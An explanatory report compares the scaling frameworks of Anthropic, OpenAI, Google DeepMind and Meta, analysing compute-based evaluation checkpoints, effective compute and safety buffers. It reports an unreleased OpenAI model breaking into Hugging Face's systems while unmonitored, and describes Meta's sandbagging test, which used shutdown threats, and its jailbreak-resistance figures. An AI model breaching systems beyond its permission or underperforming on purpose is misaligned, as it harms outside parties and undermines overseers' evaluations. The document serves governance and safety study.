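# Scaling frameworks for advanced AI models: compute checkpoints, evidence and comparison across developers

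## What is a scaling framework?

A scaling framework is an AI developer's published policy on what it will test, and which protections it must have, as its models grow more capable. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework and Meta the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. These policies concern catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic, a crippling cyberattack or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Other rules cover everyday product harms. The frameworks are largely voluntary, and each company writes its own, revises it when it sees fit and mostly judges its own compliance. However, large developers now also publish documents of this kind to satisfy rules in California and the European Union.

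### Why decide in advance

Developers make models more capable largely by devoting more computation to them. They can predict fairly well how far a larger model's average error will fall, but they are much worse at predicting which specific abilities it will have. This matters a great deal if one of those abilities is breaking into computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the company's periodic accounts of the dangers from its own models, lists as a limit of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

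OpenAI met a version of this problem in July 2026, when an unreleased model it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had a monitoring system but was not running it on that model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Misjudging a model is not quite the same as an ability appearing suddenly at a larger scale, but in both cases the model can do more than its developer prepared for.

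A developer that waits for a test result before planning its response will have to plan when it has already spent the money, the launch date is near, and competitors may be close behind. Protections also take time to build. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached that view only the night before, based on a few days of evaluations. OpenAI acknowledged that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold eleven days later because they did not yet meet the stricter security standard.

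### What grows when a model "scales"

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and can also retrain it to remove any refusals its developer built in. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the longest stage of training, a program runs trillions of words of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next piece of text a little better. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing faulty code, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

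*Inference compute* is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Allowing more of it per question lets the model work through more intermediate steps, which can improve the answer without changing the weights. Some safeguards also use inference compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors.

Compute is measured in arithmetic operations by a computer (*FLOP*). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Pretraining a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

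These distinctions matter because a policy based only on the size of the pretraining run would miss much of the growth. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it needs automated tests to keep up. Every framework therefore has to set checkpoints at which the developer must run an evaluation or make a decision. Some early frameworks set them at multiples of training compute. Others use elapsed time, a visible gain in ability or the move from one stage of development to the next.

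### If a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place

The basic form of a scaling framework is an if-then rule. In a hypothetical case, a developer worries that a future model could teach amateurs to open electronic door locks. Before training begins, the developer writes down a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Here, the threshold is that most people with no relevant background can open a common hotel lock within an hour with the model's help. The developer also writes down the *safeguards* that go with that threshold, which are a filter that blocks requests about defeating locks and computer security good enough to stop a criminal gang from copying the model's weights.

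When the model is ready, the developer recruits forty volunteers and gives twenty the model and twenty an ordinary search engine. Three people succeed with the search engine and fourteen with the model. The model has reached the threshold, so the developer may not release it until both safeguards work. The developer needs both because the filter is a separate program from the model, so a thief with the weights could run the model without it.

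Even this toy version involves several unstated choices, including which version of the model to test. A model that declines to discuss locks may still be able to explain them in detail, so testing the finished product can understate the danger if someone later gets around the refusals. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* states that the company typically assesses a version without safety mitigations and assigns the risk level on that basis.

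The choice of comparison group also matters. If the volunteers with the search engine also have last year's AI model, the new one will add little, and the same may be true every year even as the absolute level of danger rises. Companies avoid this problem by using a baseline from a fixed year in the past. For one of its biological and chemical risk tiers, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools of 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

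Test results can also leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose nine out of twenty volunteers succeed with the model, and the developer suspects that better instructions would have produced twelve. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It took this approach in its August announcement about Astra. This makes the "if" condition considerably stricter, because the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model *cannot* do X. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by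 the model. The burden of proof therefore matters as well as the threshold, since a lax rule about doubtful cases can undo a strict threshold.

The last choice is when the safeguards must be ready. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. In the lock example, a model that can only give advice is fairly harmless while it stays inside the company, but one that can open networked locks by itself is dangerous as soon as an employee connects it to the internet. The intrusion at Hugging Face was an example of the second kind of danger, since the model involved had never been on sale.

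Meta's process illustrates how the conditional works inside a company. Before training, Meta compares the planned model with similar existing ones, its own and other companies', to predict what the model will be able to do. During development it tracks performance against that prediction and uses the model's general skills to decide which specific tests to run. For example, once a model codes to a certain standard, Meta would typically test whether it could help with cyberattacks. Two officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign a risk level. Staff then apply safeguards, check that they are adequate and estimate the remaining risk. Either official can then approve deployment, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.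 In both cases, the people who apply the rule work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic was the first large developer to adopt one, and its online version history dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, describes how the company meant to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

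The practice spread beyond these three in the same month, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in February 2025, xAI's as a draft.

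### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, changed this. For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops to build protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems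 likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has some force, but a commitment that weakens when competitors refuse to match it is weakest in a race, when outsiders would most want it to hold. OpenAI has a related clause with stricter conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only after it has confirmed that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, and judged that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

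Anthropic also gave up some of the precision that the if-then form seems to offer. The company writes that it currently cannot specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold or which mitigations will then be enough. In its industry-wide recommendations, it therefore asks developers for a strong argument that a given harm is unlikely, and much less often for a particular protection. This is probably more honest than a precise rule built on tests that nobody trusts. But it also makes violations harder to spot, a drawback Anthropic acknowledges, because competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

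### The current versions

The documents change often, so any statement about one needs a version number. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 2.2 dates from May 2025 and has not been in force since February 2026.

OpenAI has kept the same text for longer. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, last updated on 15 April 2025, and most of its content dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment. It adopted some of the new practice before publishing any new text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before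 it goes to outside customers.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said at the time "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Meta's current framework succeeds its Frontier AI Framework under a new title.

For these three developers, the latest versions are as follows.

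| Developer | Framework | Latest version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (under revision since August 2026) | 15 April 2025 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | April 2026 (the title page bears no date) |

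## How does growth in compute become a checkpoint?

The earliest scaling frameworks scheduled tests by the growth of training compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each chose a multiple and planned to evaluate their models again whenever training compute had grown by that multiple since the last evaluation. In a statement for the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, Anthropic described this as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Such a rule is attractive because a developer knows its compute in advance. Before a run starts, the developer can estimate which week the run will pass four times the compute of the previous model, but cannot tell whether the new model will be able to hack into a bank.

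### Effective compute

A plain count of FLOP understates growth, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. They clean the training text, change the model's internal design or adjust the training process, and the next model is better for the same number of FLOP. *Effective compute* corrects for this, so that a run twice as efficient counts as twice as large:

E = C × A

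C is the physical compute of the run in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency, the number of FLOP a reference method would need to match one FLOP of the new method. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference, the effective compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer can work out C from its own records of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. A is much harder, and the usual approach is to start from the finished model's performance and work backwards. The developer trains a series of small models with the reference method, each with more compute than the one before. It records each model's *log-perplexity*, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text (also called cross-entropy loss; lower is better). It then fits a curve, known as a *scaling law*, to the results:

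L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L is the log-perplexity, L₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, and a and b are constants from the fit. The developer next measures the new model on the same test text and reads off the curve how much compute the reference method would have needed to do equally well. That amount is the new model's effective compute. Growth from an old model to a new one is then

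K = [(L_old − L₀) / (L_new − L₀)]^(1/b)

As an invented example, suppose the fit gives L₀ = 1.70 and b = 0.15, the last model tested had a log-perplexity of 2.20, and the new one has 2.10. K is then (0.50 / 0.40)^(1/0.15), or about 4.4. If the new run used twice as many FLOP as the old one, the remaining factor of 2.2 is algorithmic progress. A rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase would require one here. But if another analyst fits the same kind of curve and gets b = 0.17, the same measurements give a K of about 3.7, and no test is due. Analysts could plausibly disagree by this much, because the exponent comes from small models and the developer has to extrapolate it to far larger ones.

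The companies also defined effective compute differently. In 2023 Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and suggested log-perplexity on a test set as one way to track it. By 2025 Anthropic was counting only gains in the pretrained model, which it planned to measure on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. This change is sensible, since a model may get much better at chemistry while barely improving at predicting ordinary web pages, but it makes the result depend on the weights chosen. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute with another metric.

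Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced on 17 May, defines effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. A footnote adds that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token. Developers usually increase the number of weights and the amount of text together, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the square root of six is about 2.4. If better algorithms supply part of the sixfold increase, the model needs to grow less.

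Outsiders can sometimes make a fair guess at C from the number of chips in a data centre and the length of a run. They have almost no evidence for estimating A, because they would need the reference method, the results of the small training runs, the test text and the new model's score on it, and companies treat most of this as a trade secret. The secrecy also has a safety purpose. At its next level of safeguards, Anthropic committed to restricting knowledge of its training techniques to staff who need it, so that others could not use them to build dangerous models. Publishing the evidence behind an effective compute figure would conflict with that safeguard.

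An auditor bound to confidentiality could get around this problem. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with UK government guidance and recommended that companies commit to outside scrutiny of both their evaluation methods and their individual results. The calculation that determines when an evaluation is due seems to need the same scrutiny, because a developer that underestimates its effective compute will run good tests too late.

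### The 2x, 4x and 6x rules

Anthropic's September 2023 policy required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also required one every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques.

In December 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including any increase in effective compute of more than twofold and any major algorithmic breakthrough. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's shorter summary, which promised tests "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The full text is broader because the twofold increase is only one example of a reason to test. It is also vaguer because OpenAI decides which changes are non-trivial and did not set out a formula for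 effective compute.

Google chose the widest interval and used the least firm wording. It wrote that it was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to have the full framework in operation by early 2025.

| Developer and date | Compute clause | Calendar clause | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x, including during training | Every three months | 6x |
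| OpenAI, December 2023 | Any increase above 2x, and any major algorithmic breakthrough | None for tests, but a monthly internal report on risk | No figure |
| Google, May 2024 | Every 6x (an aim) | Every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | At least 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |

The calendar clauses exist because a model can become more capable after pretraining has finished. Staff may fine-tune it on new examples, connect it to a web browser or find better instructions for it, none of which adds much compute. In one hypothetical scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, a team discovers a much more effective way to prompt models and now expects a model to reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months, once its training is complete. The team asks for an urgent review of the forecast without waiting for the next doubling of compute, and the company then has to prepare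 safeguards before it can develop the model any further.

Anthropic dealt with part of this problem by defining a model as dangerous if it could reach the relevant abilities with extra work costing less than one percent of its total training cost. But testers can apply only the techniques they know about, so they have to test again when new ones appear. By 2025 Anthropic was measuring these improvements in calendar time because, it wrote, it did not yet have a metric that could estimate their effect more precisely.

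Anthropic lengthened this interval from three months to six in October 2024. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough tests and better methods. A critic in the same post called the new rule weaker than the original and objected to a promise to test "routinely", preferring a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

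A hurried test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than a careful one three months later, at least if little happens in between. But a date is the one part of these rules that is easy to audit. Anthropic admitted in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. A three-day delay is easier to establish than a test run at 4.3x growth in compute instead of 4x.

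### The safety buffer

A model tested at intervals may become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic said this was hard to avoid because developers train models in discrete sizes, and a serious evaluation takes time and usually requires fine-tuning. It therefore built in a *safety buffer* by designing its tests to raise an alarm at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one. It aimed for the gap between the two levels to correspond to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

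If the alarm goes off at an effective compute of 1, the sixfold buffer puts the danger level at 6. In the worst case, the developer tests a model just below 1, and the test raises no alarm. The next test is due when the model has grown fourfold, to just under 4. That test raises the alarm, and the model still has to grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches 6. Anthropic wanted this margin so that it could keep training during the evaluation.

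Google designed its buffer to match the interval between tests. It said it would use tests that it was confident would set off the alarm before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. If the buffer is exactly sixfold, a model that narrowly avoids the alarm at one test could be at the edge of the dangerous level by the next, with no time left to run the evaluation. Google may have intended a larger buffer. Pretraining and fine-tuning can also both improve a model in the same period. A model with five times the effective compute and two months of better fine-tuning has reached neither limit, yet the two gains together might exceed what either part of the buffer allows for.

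Under the 2023 policy, if the alarm went off and Anthropic already had the next level of security ready, it would activate that security and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and analyse the model. If the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, the company could write a new test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model had already passed the danger level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic would then revise the policy, for instance by requiring more frequent tests.

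Anthropic's policy does not explain how it arrived at a fourfold interval, and large gains in capability could go undetected within it. A developer could be training a model with three times the compute of the most capable model in the world, and the compute clause would not require any tests of it. The best argument for the wider interval is that proper evaluations occupy skilled staff for weeks, and a developer that tests constantly may test badly. Anthropic partly anticipated the concern, suggesting that more dangerous levels might justify tests at every twofold increase, or a larger buffer.

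The more serious weakness is that the buffer is measured in compute while the danger is an ability, and a smaller interval would not fix this. To set an alarm sixfold below the danger level, a developer must know what a model can do with one sixth of the compute of a dangerous model. Until someone has trained a dangerous model, the developer can only guess by extrapolating. The guess may be good enough if the ability grows smoothly, but if it appears suddenly, a model can go from harmless to dangerous within a single fourfold step, and earlier tests may show nothing unusual.

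By 2025 Anthropic relied more on judgement. Testers had to forecast informally whether further training and better elicitation would change the result before the next round of tests. When a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the next safeguards were ready.

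### How fast compute and efficiency grow

How often a 2x, 4x or 6x rule triggers a test depends on how fast effective compute grows. This rate is the growth in physical compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. In its data for 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI computing clusters grew more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, and their power needs grew about twofold. If the compute and performance rates apply to the same years, the remaining factor of two must come from elsewhere, such as longer training runs, fuller use of each cluster or training across several clusters at once. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer eventually does better to start later with newer chips and methods. So the fivefold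 rate may be harder to sustain than the growth of the clusters.

The rate of algorithmic progress is much more disputed. Published estimates include about threefold a year, about sixfold a year and far higher. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every seven and a half months at the threefold rate, and every four and a half months or slightly more at the sixfold rate.

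The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Those based on prediction error leave out much of what better data and later training add to a model's practical skills, while those based on coding or mathematics tests include more of it. Model size matters too, because a new design may save very little compute in a small model and a lot in a large one. In that case, no single figure for annual progress exists. A scaling framework ought to count whichever improvements make models more dangerous, and none of these estimates is obviously the right one for that purpose.

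### How often each rule leads to a test

Suppose effective compute grows steadily by a factor of g every year, and the developer must test whenever it has grown by a factor of m. After t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. A test is due when g^t = m, so the interval between tests is

t = ln m / ln g

in years, and there are ln g / ln m checkpoints a year. Fivefold growth in physical compute and threefold algorithmic progress give g = 15. With sixfold algorithmic progress, g = 30.

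| Rule | Interval at g = 15 | Interval at g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 4x | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6x | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

Doubling the annual growth factor, g, shortens each interval between tests by only about a fifth, because the interval depends on the logarithm of g. The choice of multiple makes a bigger difference. At either growth rate, testing after every 4x increase in compute leads to half as many tests as testing after every 2x increase.

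The same arithmetic shows whether the compute clause or the calendar clause triggers first, assuming both count from the same test. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of g a year, it grows by the fourth root of g in three months. A 4x rule therefore triggers a test before a three-month clause only if g exceeds 4⁴, or 256. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve more than 51-fold a year. For Google's combination of 6x and three months, g would have to exceed 6⁴, or 1,296.

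So under steady growth, the three-month interval would have determined when Anthropic tested under its 2023 policy, and the fourfold clause would have mattered very little. This also weakens the complaint that 4x was too wide. In three months, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.0 at g = 15 and about 2.3 at g = 30, so a company that tested every three months was in effect following something close to a 2x rule, whatever multiple its policy stated.

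The move to six months changed this. For the compute clause to come first, effective compute now has to grow more than fourfold in half a year, so g must exceed 4², or 16, which is very close to the estimates. At g = 15 the calendar clause still comes first, but only by a few days. At g = 30 the compute clause comes first by more than a month. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, the compute clause comes first only if algorithmic progress exceeds 3.2-fold a year, which is within the range that researchers dispute.

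The calculation also gives some support to the charge that the 2024 rule was weaker. At g = 15, growth between tests rises from about twofold to almost fourfold, and at g = 30 it rises from 2.3-fold to the full fourfold that the compute clause allows. In practice a test covers the whole model, so a longer gap lets gains from effective compute accumulate along with those from fine-tuning and elicitation. This weakens a reply Anthropic could make, that the six-month period concerns fine-tuning and elicitation, which its newer definition of effective compute leaves out.

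### What changes when growth comes in one large run

Developers train one model, use it for some months and then train a much larger one, rather than making their models a little larger each week. At g = 15, effective compute takes about ten months to grow tenfold. A developer could keep to that average by starting a run with ten times the effective compute every ten months.

Suppose such a run takes 100 days, with constant compute use and efficiency. The new model starts from scratch and matches its predecessor's effective compute on day 10. A 2x rule therefore requires tests at two, four and eight times that amount, on days 20, 40 and 80. A 4x rule requires one test, on day 40, and a 6x rule requires one on day 60.

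In this case the compute clause requires a test sooner than a time clause would. If the developer last ran its tests just before the run began, a three-month clause would not require another until about day 91, when the new model already has nine times the effective compute of the old one. A six-month clause would not require any test before the run ended. Under a 4x rule, the developer must test the model while more than half of the training remains and a pause could still prevent the more dangerous part.

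The buffer, however, lasts much less time. In the worst case described above, the alarm goes off at the fourfold point and the danger level is at the sixfold point. Getting from one to the other takes about 1.8 months under steady growth at g = 15, but only 20 days in the 100-day tenfold run. For a run R times as large as the last one that lasts T days, the margin is 2T/R days, so a twentyfold run of the same length leaves only ten. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that testing and the decision based on it should ideally take about a month from when they become due. At that speed, a developer relying on the old sixfold buffer would have to halt the tenfold run while it waited for the results.

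The finished model has ten times the effective compute of its predecessor but only 2.5 times that of the snapshot from day 40. If the developer counts from that snapshot, the 4x rule requires no further test at the end of training. The calendar clause would eventually require one, and a sensible company would test the final model anyway.

A test on day 40 may also underestimate the model. Anthropic warned that a model in mid-training may not yet have gone through slow or expensive stages of fine-tuning, and that its performance may not rise in a straight line with compute. Developers commonly make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which reduces prediction error, so a snapshot from day 40 will probably perform worse than a finished model trained with the same number of FLOP. If the developer measures effective compute by prediction error, as Anthropic's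 2023 definition suggested, the model will seem to reach the fourfold point after day 40, and the test will come later too.

Anthropic planned to fine-tune the snapshots before testing them and to rely on the safety buffer to cover whatever this missed. It expected to learn how to adjust task difficulty to allow for an unfinished model. It said that at higher levels of danger it might fully fine-tune each snapshot, which would give a more accurate result but take up more of the 20 days.

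## Why did fixed compute multiples lose ground, and what triggers an evaluation now?

A compute multiple is a good trigger only while a model's abilities rise with the compute the rule counts. This was roughly true in 2023, when developers made much of their progress by pretraining larger models on more text. Since then they have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, longer computation when a model is used, and better training methods, and a rule that counts pretraining FLOP misses most of these gains.

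### How capability came apart from pretraining compute

Reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with pretraining. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth as much for reinforcement learning. For its next model, it keeps pretraining the same and does ten times as much reinforcement learning. The new model gets ten times as much practice at tasks such as coding, but total compute grows only from 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a 1.8-fold increase, so none of the old 2x, 4x and 6x rules would require a test.

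Effective compute does not solve this problem, because Anthropic's 2025 definition covered only the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting text. The six-month clause covered such gains, but it applied in the same way whether they were small or large.

Compute still matters, but a developer can make a more capable model without increasing it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier that year. If so, a rule based on compute growth since GPT-4.5 would not have required any test of GPT-5. OpenAI's own framework did require one, because by then it covered every frontier model the company planned to release. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish its training compute, and Epoch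 expected compute to rise again in later models.

Computation at the time of use falls outside a training rule altogether. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89 percent of the time, with no change to its weights. Repeated attempts only help if someone can recognise the successful one, which is easy when the task is to break into a computer and much harder when it is to correct a laboratory procedure. Developers therefore also write software that has several copies of a model work on one question, and they train models to reason at length. OpenAI was referring to such advances in reasoning when it said in 2025 that it could improve models with less new training.

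Better training methods are a different problem, because effective compute can in principle account for them. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it claimed it could match the capabilities of its older model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If compute were measured only in FLOP, Meta could train a far better model than Maverick without passing any multiple. If Meta's estimate is right, a run with the new methods and the same FLOP as Maverick's would count as at least ten times larger in effective compute, enough to pass a 2x checkpoint three times and a 4x or 6x checkpoint once.

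Anthropic also found its original rule hard to carry out. In October 2024, it reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer, because its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Both techniques use more computation when the model runs, so the tests were weakest at measuring a kind of improvement that the compute clause also missed. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It removed the numerical buffer from the next version of its policy.

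### Muse Spark Contemplating: a new system without a new pretraining run

On 3 June 2026, Meta published its assessment of a system that probably would not have triggered an evaluation under a rule based on training compute. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a product in which several AI agents use the existing Muse Spark model to work on a question together and reason for longer before answering. The report mentions no new pretraining run, but it states that the system needs substantially more inference compute.

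Meta repeated only some of the tests it had run on Muse Spark. Users could reach Contemplating only through the Meta AI chat interface and could not connect it to their own tools, so Meta chose tests where better reasoning might matter in a chat. Most concerned chemistry and biology. The main results, in percent, were as follows.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Contemplating |
|---|---|---|---|
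| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4 | 52.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 55.7 | 60.9 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 87.3 | 93.7 |
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge that could aid biological weapons | 88.4 | 90.3 |
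| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge that could aid chemical weapons | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge that could aid cyberattacks | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| BioTIER | Refusal of dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 95.4 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 82.5 |

Six of the seven capability scores rose, but the molecular biology score fell, so Meta's phrase "consistent improvement" in chemistry and biology slightly overstates the results. The largest gains were 6.4 points on laboratory procedures and 5.2 on pathogens. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Meta concluded that the improvement was unlikely to change the risk meaningfully, and noted that the virology and pathogen results were within the range of existing frontier models.

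The risk level stayed the same partly because Muse Spark's rating was already "high", so a somewhat better score could not raise it unless the system became "critical". Meta had been unable to rule out "high" chemical and biological risk for Muse Spark without safeguards, and it gave Contemplating the same rating. The practical question was whether the existing safeguards would still work. Meta's framework gives an example of an acceptable result, which is refusing at least 80 percent of BioTIER's requests, and at least 40 percent when users try standard tricks to get round the refusals. Contemplating refused 95.4 percent of the plain requests and about 92 percent under the most successful of five such tricks. With these safeguards in place, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", as it had for Muse Spark.

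For cyberattacks, Meta mostly relied on its earlier results. Muse Spark had solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on a single attempt, while Anthropic reported 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set. Meta then ran one new experiment to test whether the multi-agent method would make Muse Spark better at hacking if it had tools. On some of its hardest challenges, Meta compared a similar multi-agent arrangement with repeated attempts by Muse Spark, giving both the same budget at several levels from $10 to $500 per challenge. Repeated attempts succeeded more often at every budget, so Meta treated the earlier results as an upper bound on Contemplating's hacking ability.

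This is a good experiment because it holds spending constant and tests the component that changed. It is less informative about biology. A hacking challenge shows at once whether an attempt worked, so repeated attempts are very effective. Someone with ten different laboratory procedures cannot easily tell which is correct, so a system that compares the answers and chooses among them might help much more. The improved biology scores are at least consistent with this.

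Meta also looked for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It threatened to discontinue the model and then asked it questions from the biology tests. On the pathogens test, refusals rose from 2.1 to 55.9 percent, but the model scored 67.4 percent on the questions it did answer, compared with 60.9 percent normally. The model's written reasoning suggested that it took the threats as an attempt to trick it into unsafe behaviour. Meta concluded that the model was refusing for safety reasons, not hiding its abilities, but acknowledged that the two can look alike from outside.

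Meta tested Contemplating only as users would encounter it, with all the protections of the Meta AI product. The system refused every request on a test of manipulating people through conversation, so Meta learned that the safeguards worked but not how well the system could manipulate people without them. Meta could have separated the effect of the safeguards from the system's underlying ability more clearly by testing a version without refusal training, as it had for Muse Spark.

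Its decision therefore depends heavily on the product remaining a chat service to which users can't connect their own tools, and seems reasonable within those limits. Meta postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help with novel biological weapons until a future deployment requires one. Its framework requires it to update its published assessment promptly if a change such as wider access materially alters the risk.

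### How Anthropic's trigger changed

Anthropic moved away from compute more gradually than the dates of its policies suggest. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, it first ran a quick preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment. Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

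- It performed better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains by an amount equal to "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time. If a model met neither condition and the officer did not order an assessment, Anthropic did not have to test it further.

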